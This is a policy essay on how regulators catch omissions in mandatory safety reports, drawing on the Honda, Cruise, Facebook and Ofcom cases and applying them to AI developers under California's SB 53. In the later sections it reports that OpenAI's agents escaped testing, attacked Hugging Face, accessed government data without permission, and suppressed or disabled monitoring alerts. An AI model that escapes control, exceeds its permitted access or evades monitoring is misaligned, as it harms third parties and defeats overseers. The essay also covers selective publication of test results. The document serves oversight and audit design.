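After a series of fatal crashes involving Firestone tyres, Congress required larger carmakers to send quarterly reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the reports must include claims about deaths and injuries and the numbers of complaints and warranty claims. The agency checks the reports for signs of a defect. From July 2003 to June 2014, Honda reported 1,144 deaths and injuries and left out 1,729, about 60 per cent of the total. Eight of the missing cases involved ruptured air bags made by Takata, according to *Honda will pay $70 million in fines for not reporting car deaths* (Nawaguna, 2015). Those air bags led to one of the largest recalls in history.

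Honda gave three explanations for its incomplete reports. Staff had not entered the dates when some claims arrived, so the software left those claims out. Programming errors had excluded other cases. Honda had also read the phrase "notice received by a manufacturer" as excluding certain documents from third parties. The company separately admitted omitting whole categories of warranty claims and customer campaigns since the reporting duty began in 2003.

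Accounts of the discovery differ, but they can all be true. Honda said that an outside audit had found the errors after regulators demanded information, according to Americus Times-Recorder's *U.S. regulators hit Honda with record fine of $70 million*. Automotive Fleet's *NHTSA Fines Honda $70M for Lapses in Reporting* (2015) says that regulators had ordered the audit. *Honda Fined $70 Million For Failing to Report Deaths and Injuries* says that the Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, had found evidence of missing reports and asked for an investigation. Honda admitted that an employee had noticed a problem in 2011 and that NHTSA had raised a discrepancy in 2012, and that it had not followed up properly on either.

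An officer could truthfully have signed each quarterly report "to my knowledge" for years. Signing "after reasonable inquiry" would have been harder to defend from 2011 onwards, when asking the staff who compiled the reports might have uncovered the problem. Neither wording would have settled the argument about third-party documents, because an officer who accepted the company's interpretation could sincerely believe the reports were complete.

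NHTSA imposed two $35 million penalties on Honda in December 2014, one for failing to report deaths and injuries and one for the other missing reports. The law allowed fines of up to $7,000 a day for each violation but capped the total for a related series of violations at $35 million. With 1,729 missing claims, daily fines would have reached the cap in three days, so the remaining 11 years of violations did not increase the penalty. NHTSA's head, Mark Rosekind, asked Congress to raise the cap to $300 million, and in 2015 Congress raised it to $105 million. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Honda Fined $70 Million*, Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety said the penalty was too small because Honda had failed to report, among other things, a defect in Takata's air bags.

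The other terms probably did more to make later reports complete. Honda had to supply the missing reports, write new procedures, train its staff every year and pay for two outside audits. It also had to publish the audit reports, and could not withhold any part as privileged or confidential. The settlement released Honda and its directors, officers and employees from civil penalties for the reporting failures. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016) closed the agency's inquiry but said that this was not a judgment on how well Honda had met its obligations under the agreement.

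Honda's penalty came in a year when NHTSA issued more than $126 million in civil penalties, which the U.S. Department of Transportation (2015) said was more than the agency had collected in its history. A year later NHTSA fined Fiat Chrysler $70 million, also for under-reporting deaths and injuries. The second case could mean that Honda's penalty had not deterred others, or that it had led the agency and the companies to look harder at old reports. Fiat Chrysler's omissions went back many years, so a penalty in 2014 could not have deterred most of them.

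### Cruise and the dragged pedestrian

The closest completed case involving an AI developer is that of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary. An AI system drove Cruise's cars, the company's staff knew within hours what the system had done, and officials relied on the staff to tell them what had happened.

Cruise had to satisfy three regulators. NHTSA required companies that operate automated vehicles to report serious crashes within a day and update the report after ten days. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued permits for driverless cars and could suspend them if a company misrepresented safety information. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licensed the passenger service, prohibited companies from misleading it.

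On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. It then started to pull over while she was underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

The next day Cruise employees met officials from several agencies and played a video of the crash, but did not mention the dragging. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA described the collision but also left out the dragging. These reports were half-truths, since everything in them could be accurate and a reader would still think the car had hit the woman and stayed put.

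Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees, including senior managers and lawyers, had known about the dragging before the company met the DMV. Cruise had planned to show officials the video rather than describe the dragging, but a poor internet connection probably kept some of them from seeing all of it, and nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that employees had set out to deceive them.

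The DMV heard about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. The Public Utilities Commission obtained it six days later. The delay was less than three weeks, by far the shortest of these cases. A camera had recorded the whole event, and several agencies were comparing what Cruise had told them. A dangerous-capability test inside an AI company lacks both safeguards, because it happens out of sight and often no other agency has a copy of the result.

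The sanctions arrived over 13 months:

- **October 2023.** The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment with immediate effect, and the Public Utilities Commission suspended its permit to carry passengers in driverless cars.
- **June 2024.** The commission approved a penalty of $112,500 for misleading it for 15 days. It could have charged up to $100,000 a day, or $1.5 million.
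- **September 2024.** Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and to accept at least two years of closer reporting.
- **November 2024.** Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which the government agrees to drop the charge if the company meets certain conditions, here for three years.

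Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days after the suspension. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and in December the company dismissed nine executives and cut about a quarter of its staff. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The criminal case against Cruise rested on its written report to NHTSA rather than on what employees had failed to say in meetings, which supports the idea that an omission is easier to punish when it is in a document. But prosecutors obtained Cruise's admission without a signed statement of completeness, and they announced no charges against individuals. If one named person had been required to sign that the report omitted nothing material, that person would have struggled to claim ignorance, because more than 100 colleagues knew the facts. It is less certain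 that the threat of personal punishment would have changed the report, since Cruise's lawyers and managers already knew about the dragging and still let the report omit it.

### Wrong answers to official questions

The other cases began when a regulator asked for information, as the European Commission can under the AI Act.

When Facebook bought the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014, EU merger rules required it to give the European Commission correct information in its notification and replies to questions. Facebook told the Commission twice that it had no reliable way to match its users with WhatsApp's automatically, and the Commission approved the deal. In August 2016, WhatsApp announced that it might link its users' phone numbers to their Facebook accounts. The Commission concluded that such matching had been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook employees had known it.

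The false answers stood for two years and came to light only because Facebook began matching WhatsApp users with Facebook users, which it had said it could not do. In May 2017, two years before the FTC order that made Mark Zuckerberg certify the company's privacy compliance, the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million. The Commission found that Facebook had been at least negligent but reduced the fine because it had cooperated. Facebook said its errors were unintentional. The Commission did not revoke its approval of the merger, for which Facebook had agreed to pay $19 billion, because it had also considered what would happen if the company could match users and had found no reason to block the deal.

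In 2019 the Commission fined General Electric €52 million for denying, during a merger review, that it was developing a type of large offshore wind turbine. A third party had told the Commission that the company was already offering one to customers. General Electric had given its answer in January 2017, before the Commission fined Facebook, so the case does not show whether that fine deterred anyone.

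Ofcom, the United Kingdom's communications regulator, has fined companies for smaller failures. In 2023 it asked TikTok how many people used its parental controls, for a report meant to help parents. TikTok sent figures, then told Ofcom three months later that they were wrong. It supplied accurate ones in March 2024, more than seven months after the original deadline. By then Ofcom had dropped the material from its report. Ofcom fined TikTok £1.875 million in July 2024.

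Fenix, which runs the adult-content site OnlyFans, told Ofcom that its age-checking software challenged anyone who appeared to be under 23, when the real setting was 20. The software's supplier told Fenix about the error in January 2024, and Fenix reported it to Ofcom later that month. By then the wrong figure had gone uncorrected for well over a year. Ofcom fined Fenix £1.05 million in March 2025. Fenix had apparently repeated the number without checking it, and could have met a duty to inquire before signing by asking the supplier one question.

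The Online Safety Act 2023 gave Ofcom stronger powers. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can require the company to name a senior manager responsible for its answers. That manager can be prosecuted for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent the company from committing certain offences, such as knowingly giving false information. No individual was fined in the cases described here.

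Ofcom can also add daily penalties. In October 2025 it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring requests for information, including one for a copy of its risk assessment, and added £100 a day for up to 60 days, a maximum of £6,000. 4chan, an American company, rejected Ofcom's authority and had already sued it in a US court. Daily penalties have little effect if they are this low or the regulator cannot collect them.

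### How the fines compare with the companies

The table compares each main penalty with the company's approximate annual revenue around the time of the penalty or the violation. Cruise had little revenue of its own, so the table uses General Motors' revenue.

| Company | Penalty | Approximate annual revenue | Penalty as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont, 2005 | $10.25 million | $27 billion | 0.04% |
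| Honda, 2014 | $70 million | $115 billion | 0.06% |
| Facebook, 2017 | €110 million | €25 billion | 0.4% |
| TikTok's UK company, 2024 | £1.875 million | £3.7 billion | 0.05% |
| Cruise, 2024, all three fines | $2.1 million | $172 billion (General Motors) | 0.001% |
| Fenix, 2025 | £1.05 million | £1.05 billion | 0.1% |

Several of these penalties were records or legal maximums, but all were below half of one per cent of the company's revenue. For the AI developer with revenue of $20 billion, a penalty at Honda's percentage would be about $12 million, and one at Facebook's would be about $88 million. If the developer gained $10 million from an omission and the chance of detection were one in ten, its expected penalty would be $1.2 million or $8.8 million, so it would still expect to profit in either case.

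Revenue is only a rough guide, because a penalty should be compared with the gain from the omission. For DuPont, earnings from PFOA are a better measure, and Nathaniel Rich reported in the *New York Times Magazine* in 2016 that the whole $16.5 million settlement was less than 2 per cent of what the company had earned from the chemical in a single year. In 2017 DuPont and its former subsidiary Chemours agreed to pay far more, $671 million, to settle about 3,550 injury claims from people who had been exposed. That money was compensation for harm, not a penalty for the missing reports, but the internal documents helped to make the claims possible.

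### Losing a permit

Cruise's three fines came to about seven hours of its 2023 losses, and General Motors could easily pay a $500,000 fine. Twenty-two days after the crash, long before any regulator had settled on a fine, the suspension stopped Cruise's business in the state where it had been charging passengers, and General Motors could not pay to get the permit back. No statute capped the cost of the suspension, which depended on how much Cruise had invested in driverless cars.

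The collapse had other causes besides the omission. In suspending Cruise, the DMV said that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. It might have acted on the first ground alone. The dragging also led to a recall of 950 cars. General Motors later cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. But Waymo, Cruise's main rival, kept operating in San Francisco under the same regulators, so officials had not turned against driverless cars in general.

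Suspending a company over an incomplete report also punishes employees and customers who had nothing to do with the omission, and a regulator may hesitate to suspend a service that hospitals or government offices depend on. San Franciscans could take another taxi when Cruise was suspended, but withdrawing a widely used AI model could interrupt thousands of other companies' products. A regulator could instead suspend only the release of new models until the developer corrected its report.

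Either version requires a permit that can be suspended, and frontier developers in California do not need a permit to release a model. New York's mandatory disclosure statement is closer to a permit, but the stated consequence of filing a false statement is the daily charge, not an order to stop.

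## What AI developers have disclosed and left out

AI developers have reported under California's SB 53 for less than a year, so there is not yet a compliance record like the one for clinical trials. Researchers have scored how much the companies publish, and a watchdog group has compared OpenAI's reports with the company's promises. California has also sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that the company misled the public about its safety.

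### Scores for openness

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The average was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies were least open about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models. The researchers changed some indicators and added companies between the two editions, so the fall does not mean every company published less.

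Few of the gaps that lower a developer's index score would count as omissions under an attestation. SB 53 does not require disclosures about training data, so a developer could score badly on the training data indicators and still truthfully sign that its transparency report was complete. Companies also earn points on the index for publishing information, whether or not it is accurate.

In December 2025, the French non-profit SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored only 52 per cent. Most companies did not set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept or specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. The scores depend on the raters' judgment, and a low score indicates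 that a company's plan is vague, not that the company hid results. Vague plans still matter for attestations, because a developer that promises less in its framework can be accused of fewer omissions from its reports.

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, a 2025 study from Maastricht University, examined more than 30,000 annual reports that over 7,000 companies filed with the SEC. The share that mentioned a risk from AI rose from 4 per cent in 2020 to more than 43 per cent in 2024, but many of the passages were generic. Most of these companies use AI rather than build it, and OpenAI and Anthropic, as private companies, filed no such reports in those years. The finding is still relevant because executives certified these reports under Sarbanes-Oxley, and that evidently did not prevent a lot of generic disclosure.

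To prove an omission, an investigator has to show that the developer had the missing information and a duty to report it. None of these studies checked what information companies held internally, so their scores measure how little developers publish but don't establish that anyone broke a rule.

### Choosing which results to publish

A developer can mislead readers with accurate results by choosing which tests, model versions and attempts to report. The clearest public examples involve capability scores, which companies want to be high.

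In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The version it released the following April scored about 10 per cent when the research group Epoch AI tested it. OpenAI's earlier test had used a different version and more computing power. Both scores could be accurate, but a customer who saw only the first would have overestimated the released model.

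Meta did something similar in April 2025 with Llama 4. It advertised a high score on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, but the score belonged to an experimental chat version that Meta had not released. Meta's announcement mentioned this, but the leaderboard's operators said the company should have made it clearer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before the launch. A company that can test many variants and publish only the best score benefits from luck as well as skill. Several of the study's researchers worked for Cohere, a Meta competitor, and the leaderboard's operators disputed parts of their analysis.

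In a safety test, the developer usually hopes for a low score. Suppose a model can guide an untrained volunteer through a dangerous laboratory step in one attempt out of five. If the developer makes three attempts, it has a 51 per cent chance of seeing no successes. If it runs three batches of three attempts, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one batch has no successes, and the developer could report that batch alone without saying anything false. If it makes 20 attempts and reports them all, the chance of seeing no successes falls to about 1 per cent.

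To notice such a gap, a reader needs to know how many attempts the developer made, which version it tested, whether the safeguards were on, and how much time and computing power it allowed. A list of planned tests, made before the results are known, would also reveal tests the developer cancelled or left out. Trial sponsors have to register their studies, but SB 53 does not require developers to register their tests.

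Comparisons between models need the same detail. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's newest model is significantly less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions. That comparison alone doesn't show how often either model takes such actions.

### A dispute over safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

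The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, has accused OpenAI several times of breaking SB 53. Its first complaint, in February 2026, concerned the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. In the model's system card, OpenAI wrote that this was the first launch it had treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks. OpenAI added that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

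*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released such a model without these safeguards. If so, the company might have breached its duty under SB 53 to follow its own framework.

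OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card. It also said, based on proxy tests and its own experts' judgment, that the model had not shown such autonomy, though it had no definitive way to measure it.

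The Midas Project doubted that OpenAI could rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have clarified the rules before the launch. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

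Because OpenAI published its interpretation, this dispute is mainly about whether it kept a promise rather than whether it hid something. An officer who agreed with the interpretation could honestly have attested that the report was complete, much as a Honda officer might have accepted the company's narrow reading of which claims it had to report. The attestation would have been more useful if it had also covered the evidence on autonomy, including any proxy test that contradicted OpenAI's conclusion.

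The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* that the models had apparently worked independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now that OpenAI could no longer say its models lacked long-range autonomy.

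He and Calvin also thought the models had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level, where OpenAI had promised to halt development until it specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the level but promised a technical report after a review. Johnston acknowledged that the definition of "Critical" left room for dispute. It refers to unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have included the most severe kind. An attestation cannot settle a disagreement about such a loosely worded threshold.

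### Missing risk tiers

The second set of allegations concerns something closer to a true omission. In May 2026, OpenAI published another policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it said explained how its practices aligned with emerging legal requirements, including California's law. The Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks and included internal practices that went beyond the law.

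OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out risk tiers for cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The company is supposed to give each new model a tier from one to three in every category, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), a Romanian account of reporting by Fortune. The tier determines which protections OpenAI has promised to apply.

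The Midas Project said that OpenAI had published no tiers for any of its three major releases since May: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The group also said that the system cards had no sections matching the four categories.

OpenAI disputed the Midas Project's interpretation and said it complied with California law. It had instead assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. That may answer part of the complaint, since readers can learn a good deal about cybersecurity risk from that framework. But the Midas Project said the framework does not separately assess loss of control, the danger that OpenAI's agents had just demonstrated.

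Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company assigned the missing tiers. If it did, the transparency reports may have omitted assessment summaries that SB 53 required. If it never assigned them, it had no results to disclose, but it may have broken its promise to follow the framework. OpenAI could argue that its Preparedness ratings serve the same purpose.

A signed attestation would help here by making OpenAI choose between these explanations. Before attesting that each report contained every assessment the framework required, an officer would need to find out whether OpenAI had assigned a loss-of-control tier. She could not sign if the company had withheld the tier or never assigned one. She might still sign if she believed the older ratings were equivalent, but investigators would then have a specific claim to test.

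SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so OpenAI would owe at most $3 million if a court treated each of the three reports as one violation, or up to $12 million if it counted each missing tier as a separate violation.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026. He then served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. His department accuses OpenAI of endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild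 West*, 2026). No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

California is suing OpenAI on two grounds, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The first is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is public nuisance, because the state says the testing harmed or endangered a considerable number of people.

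Neither IBTimes UK nor the other news organisations cited here mention a claim under SB 53. The state could still raise SB 53 indirectly, because California courts let plaintiffs use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce other statutes. Bonta may also have preferred the older law because it covers misleading statements about any aspect of a business, while SB 53 covers only those about catastrophic risk or a developer's compliance with its own framework.

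The allegation of deception is the easiest to compare with the earlier cases. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports the Attorney General's claim that OpenAI assured the public its experimental tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. If he is right, OpenAI's own incidents contradicted its assurances, so the state, unlike the investors in *Macquarie*, does not have to rely on silence alone.

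### More than 80 losses of control

NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers have found.

The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without a list of the incidents. Bonta has called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and his office has referred to "at least 80 cyber incidents". IBTimes UK notes that these are cases OpenAI reported itself, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been brief escapes that reached nobody else's computers. OpenAI may also have defined losing control broadly, in which case its more conscientious count would make it look worse than a rival that counted narrowly.

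The public record of incidents was much less complete than OpenAI's own. The state learned the total number of incidents by investigating, and nobody could have worked it out from the company's published reports. This doesn't establish that OpenAI had a duty to publish the other incidents.

The two sides also disagree about the subpoena. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state as saying that OpenAI answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. The state accuses the company of withholding "the full universe of incidents known to the company". *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the Attorney General's office also said OpenAI had not answered "detailed questions" about the incidents.

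In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, objected that California's suit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to. He also pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports the company had published and to its stronger safeguards. OpenAI says it has notified the affected organisations.

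OpenAI's thin first answer does not prove concealment, since less than seven weeks passed between the subpoena and the lawsuit, and companies often negotiate over what a subpoena covers and supply documents in stages. But the answer resembles the low opening bids that wealthy Minnesota taxpayers seem to have made when they expected an audit. An officer who had to certify the answer could not have certified that a few dozen redacted messages were everything OpenAI held on more than 80 incidents. She could have signed a statement listing what the company had not yet supplied, so the state would have known what to ask for next.

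California has asked for a penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation it proves. If each of 80 incidents counted as a violation by both named defendants, the total would be $400,000. Under SB 53, 80 violations could cost up to $80 million. A court might count misleading statements rather than incidents, however, which could raise the total far above $400,000. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation. California has also asked the court to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change its testing. Either might cost OpenAI more than the fines.

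### Which incidents SB 53 made reportable

SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. They must report a model deceiving them, even if no harm results, when it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The table applies these conditions to incidents described in coverage of the lawsuit.

| Incident | Closest category | Reportable on the published facts? |
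|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 | Loss of control, or deception | Not as loss of control, since nobody has reported a death or injury; arguable as deception |
| OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026 | Loss of control | Apparently not, for the same reason |
| Agents allegedly gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI | Deception | Only if the agents deceived OpenAI and the other conditions were met |
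| OpenAI found that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring | Deception | The closest fit, if agents actually did this and it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| Most of the other losses of control | Unknown | Impossible to judge without a description |

Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack to California depends on how a reportable incident is defined. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, so OpenAI could argue that the test was designed to provoke hacking. The state could answer that the test was not designed to provoke an escape or an attack on a real company. If the incident qualified, OpenAI had 15 days from discovering it to notify California's Office of Emergency Services. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, so it knew about the incident by then.

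An officer could therefore have signed a statement that OpenAI had reported every critical safety incident, and the statement might have been true even if the company had reported none of the 80. An attestation would apply to more of these events only if the law required developers to report near misses, or if the statement covered a full list of losses of control. OpenAI itself supported stronger rules in August, when it asked California to add to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

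The transparency reports might have covered more, because OpenAI was supposed to assess each new model for loss of control under the framework it published in May. Repeated escapes during testing would be important evidence for that assessment, and a summary that left them out could be misleading. Some incidents may also have appeared in OpenAI's confidential summaries of internal risk.

The Australian access exposes another gap in SB 53. Developers send incident reports to a California office, but even one that reports fully does not have to warn the organisation whose system its agents entered. The state has separately alleged that OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to government databases holding sensitive health information. People whose records an AI agent has read may need to know quickly, but California's reporting deadline would not help them even if the incident were reportable.

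OpenAI also admitted, according to NPR, that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. In an August letter to the company about the attack, the Iowa Department of Justice (2026) cited a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI had failed to notice the hacking for a week. If so, an officer who signed a disclosure as complete "to my knowledge" that week could have left out the attack and still told the truth. Reasonable inquiry might have found the attack, but only if the company had kept the logs and someone knew to look at them.

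### What companies disclosed voluntarily

Developers sometimes publish damaging information that the law probably does not require. NPR reports that Anthropic and Meta have said their AI systems hacked into places they should not have. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Nobody had reported a death or injury, so these breaches probably fell outside California's definition of a loss-of-control incident too.

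These admissions count against the view that developers disclose only what penalties force them to. OpenAI's first disclosure is weaker evidence of candour, because the hacking of Hugging Face was already public when OpenAI accepted responsibility. Anthropic made its announcement nine days after OpenAI's. It may have wanted to warn others, but economic theory offers another explanation. Once one developer admits a problem that its rivals may share, customers have more reason to wonder why the rivals are silent.

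Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* says that OpenAI and other companies often disclosed escapes weeks or months afterwards, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. In a September letter to OpenAI's chief executive, US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited new evidence that the company's agents had hijacked public websites to coordinate with one another. He called this a wider campaign than OpenAI had disclosed, and objected to reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of the failures.

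Readers also cannot tell from a voluntary disclosure how much remains unpublished. Anthropic's account of three breached organisations does not establish that there were only three, and OpenAI's early disclosures did not indicate a total above 80. A signed count would be more informative than another detailed account of a single incident, if the developer also explained what it had counted.

On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents and said it would err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". This promise is broader than SB 53 requires. If the disclosure framework is separate from the safety framework that SB 53 enforces, OpenAI could break the promise without a penalty under that law. California might still treat a broken promise as a deceptive business practice, but it would first have to discover the undisclosed incident.

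## How omissions could be found

A verifier can check whether a statement in a safety report is accurate by looking for the evidence behind it. An omitted result leaves no statement to check, so to find omissions, the verifier has to start with the evidence and look for it in the report. Financial auditors use both methods. They test whether a company's recorded sales are real by picking entries from the accounts and looking for the matching delivery notes. To find sales missing from the accounts, they start with the delivery notes instead.

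The second test needs an independent list of what the report should contain. If the head of safety in the earlier example compiled that list from her own report, it would contain only the seven tests she reported and could not reveal an omission. A useful list comes from someone else or from a machine, ideally before anyone knows the results.

### Records to check a report against

AI companies produce several such lists in the course of their work, and people outside the company hold others.

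| Source | An omission it could reveal | An omission it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and training logs | A completed test with a bad result that the report leaves out | A test that a contractor ran on its own computers |
| Accounts of computing use | A large training run that the company never mentioned | A small test, such as the pathogen trial with volunteers |
| Incident tickets | An agent's escape that engineers recorded and then closed as a software fault | An escape that nobody at the company noticed |
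| Unredacted records | A bad result that the company blacked out as a trade secret | A result that nobody put in the document in the first place |
| Reports from affected third parties | An agent's intrusion into another organisation's systems | A test result that never left the company |
| Staff | A test that managers cancelled because they expected it to go badly | Something known only to a few people who all want to hide it |

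Logs are the best starting point for most tests, because software usually writes them before anyone can decide that a result is unwelcome. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors check random samples of them. Suppose the logs list 200 test runs and the auditor compares 20 at random with the report. If the developer left out 20 of the 200, the auditor has about an 89 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. If it left out only the pathogen result, the chance is 10 per cent. Sampling can expose repeated omissions but will probably miss a single one, so an auditor should check every run that tests for the most dangerous capabilities.

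Compute accounting means tracking how a company uses its computing power, to check whether its disclosed activities account for the total. If its chips ran for 10 million hours in a quarter and its disclosed projects account for 9 million, the auditor can ask about the rest. A training run would be hard to hide in a small gap, but a test that used 500 chip-hours would be 0.005 per cent of the total, far too little to notice. Brundage and colleagues warn that compute accounting is technically difficult, and that auditors doing less thorough audits would probably have to trust the company's figures.

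California requires developers to keep unredacted information for five years, so an investigator can compare the public and private versions of a document. However, the duty applies only to what the developer redacted, so it would not stop a developer from deleting the logs of a test it never mentioned. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal law by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would penalise developers for failing to keep certain records. The penalty applies to filings about how far AI has automated the company's own research, but a law could extend it to safety tests.

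Auditors can also check one set of records against another. If the computing accounts show that a model ran for three days but the test logs for those days are blank, someone may have deleted the entries. An outside evaluator's copy of a result is a better check because the developer cannot delete it, but it helps only if the evaluator's contract lets it show the result to the regulator.

Strategic ignorance is harder to find, because a cancelled test produces no result to look for. An auditor would need a test plan that the developer had registered in advance, meeting notes about the cancellation, or an employee willing to talk. ARI wants examiners to inspect a developer's safety practices as well as test its models, because only the inspection can show that the developer skipped a test.

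### What each level of audit could establish

The January 2026 audit plan by Brundage and colleagues sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The table shows the access each level requires and what an auditor could say about missing information at that level.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could find | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of one system, some internal documents, written statements from the company | Glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents | Any deliberate concealment; undisclosed systems and training runs |
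| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; samples of training and test logs, computing records, past incidents, interviews across departments | Selective use of favourable test results, in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; all models, relevant staff and internal messages about safety | Most concealment, including undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
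| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate selective disclosure and even small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An AAL-1 auditor would probably miss the three unpublished tests, because auditors at this level largely take the company's formal statements at face value. A signed attestation would be another such statement, so it could not be independent evidence that the report was complete.

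An AAL-2 auditor would have a real chance of finding the pathogen test, through the logs or an interview with the person who hired the contractor. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an audit offers much evidence about whether the disclosure is complete. The auditor still assumes that the unsampled areas resemble the sampled ones and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. An auditor who finds no missing results can honestly say only that they found none in the areas they examined, which is a weaker claim than the one the officer signs.

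Checking the list of tests for omissions also requires a list of models. Developers keep many versions of a model, including internal research versions and ones with fewer safeguards. Brundage and colleagues call it "portfolio blindness" when an audit correctly clears the flagship product but misses a riskier version elsewhere in the company. A head of safety could publish every test of the released model and still omit an alarming result from a version that only the company's engineers use.

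If a company withholds records without an adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. For example, if a developer withheld its test logs for March, the auditor would report that it could not rule out missing results for that month. This gives the company a reason to cooperate even if no law compels it to.

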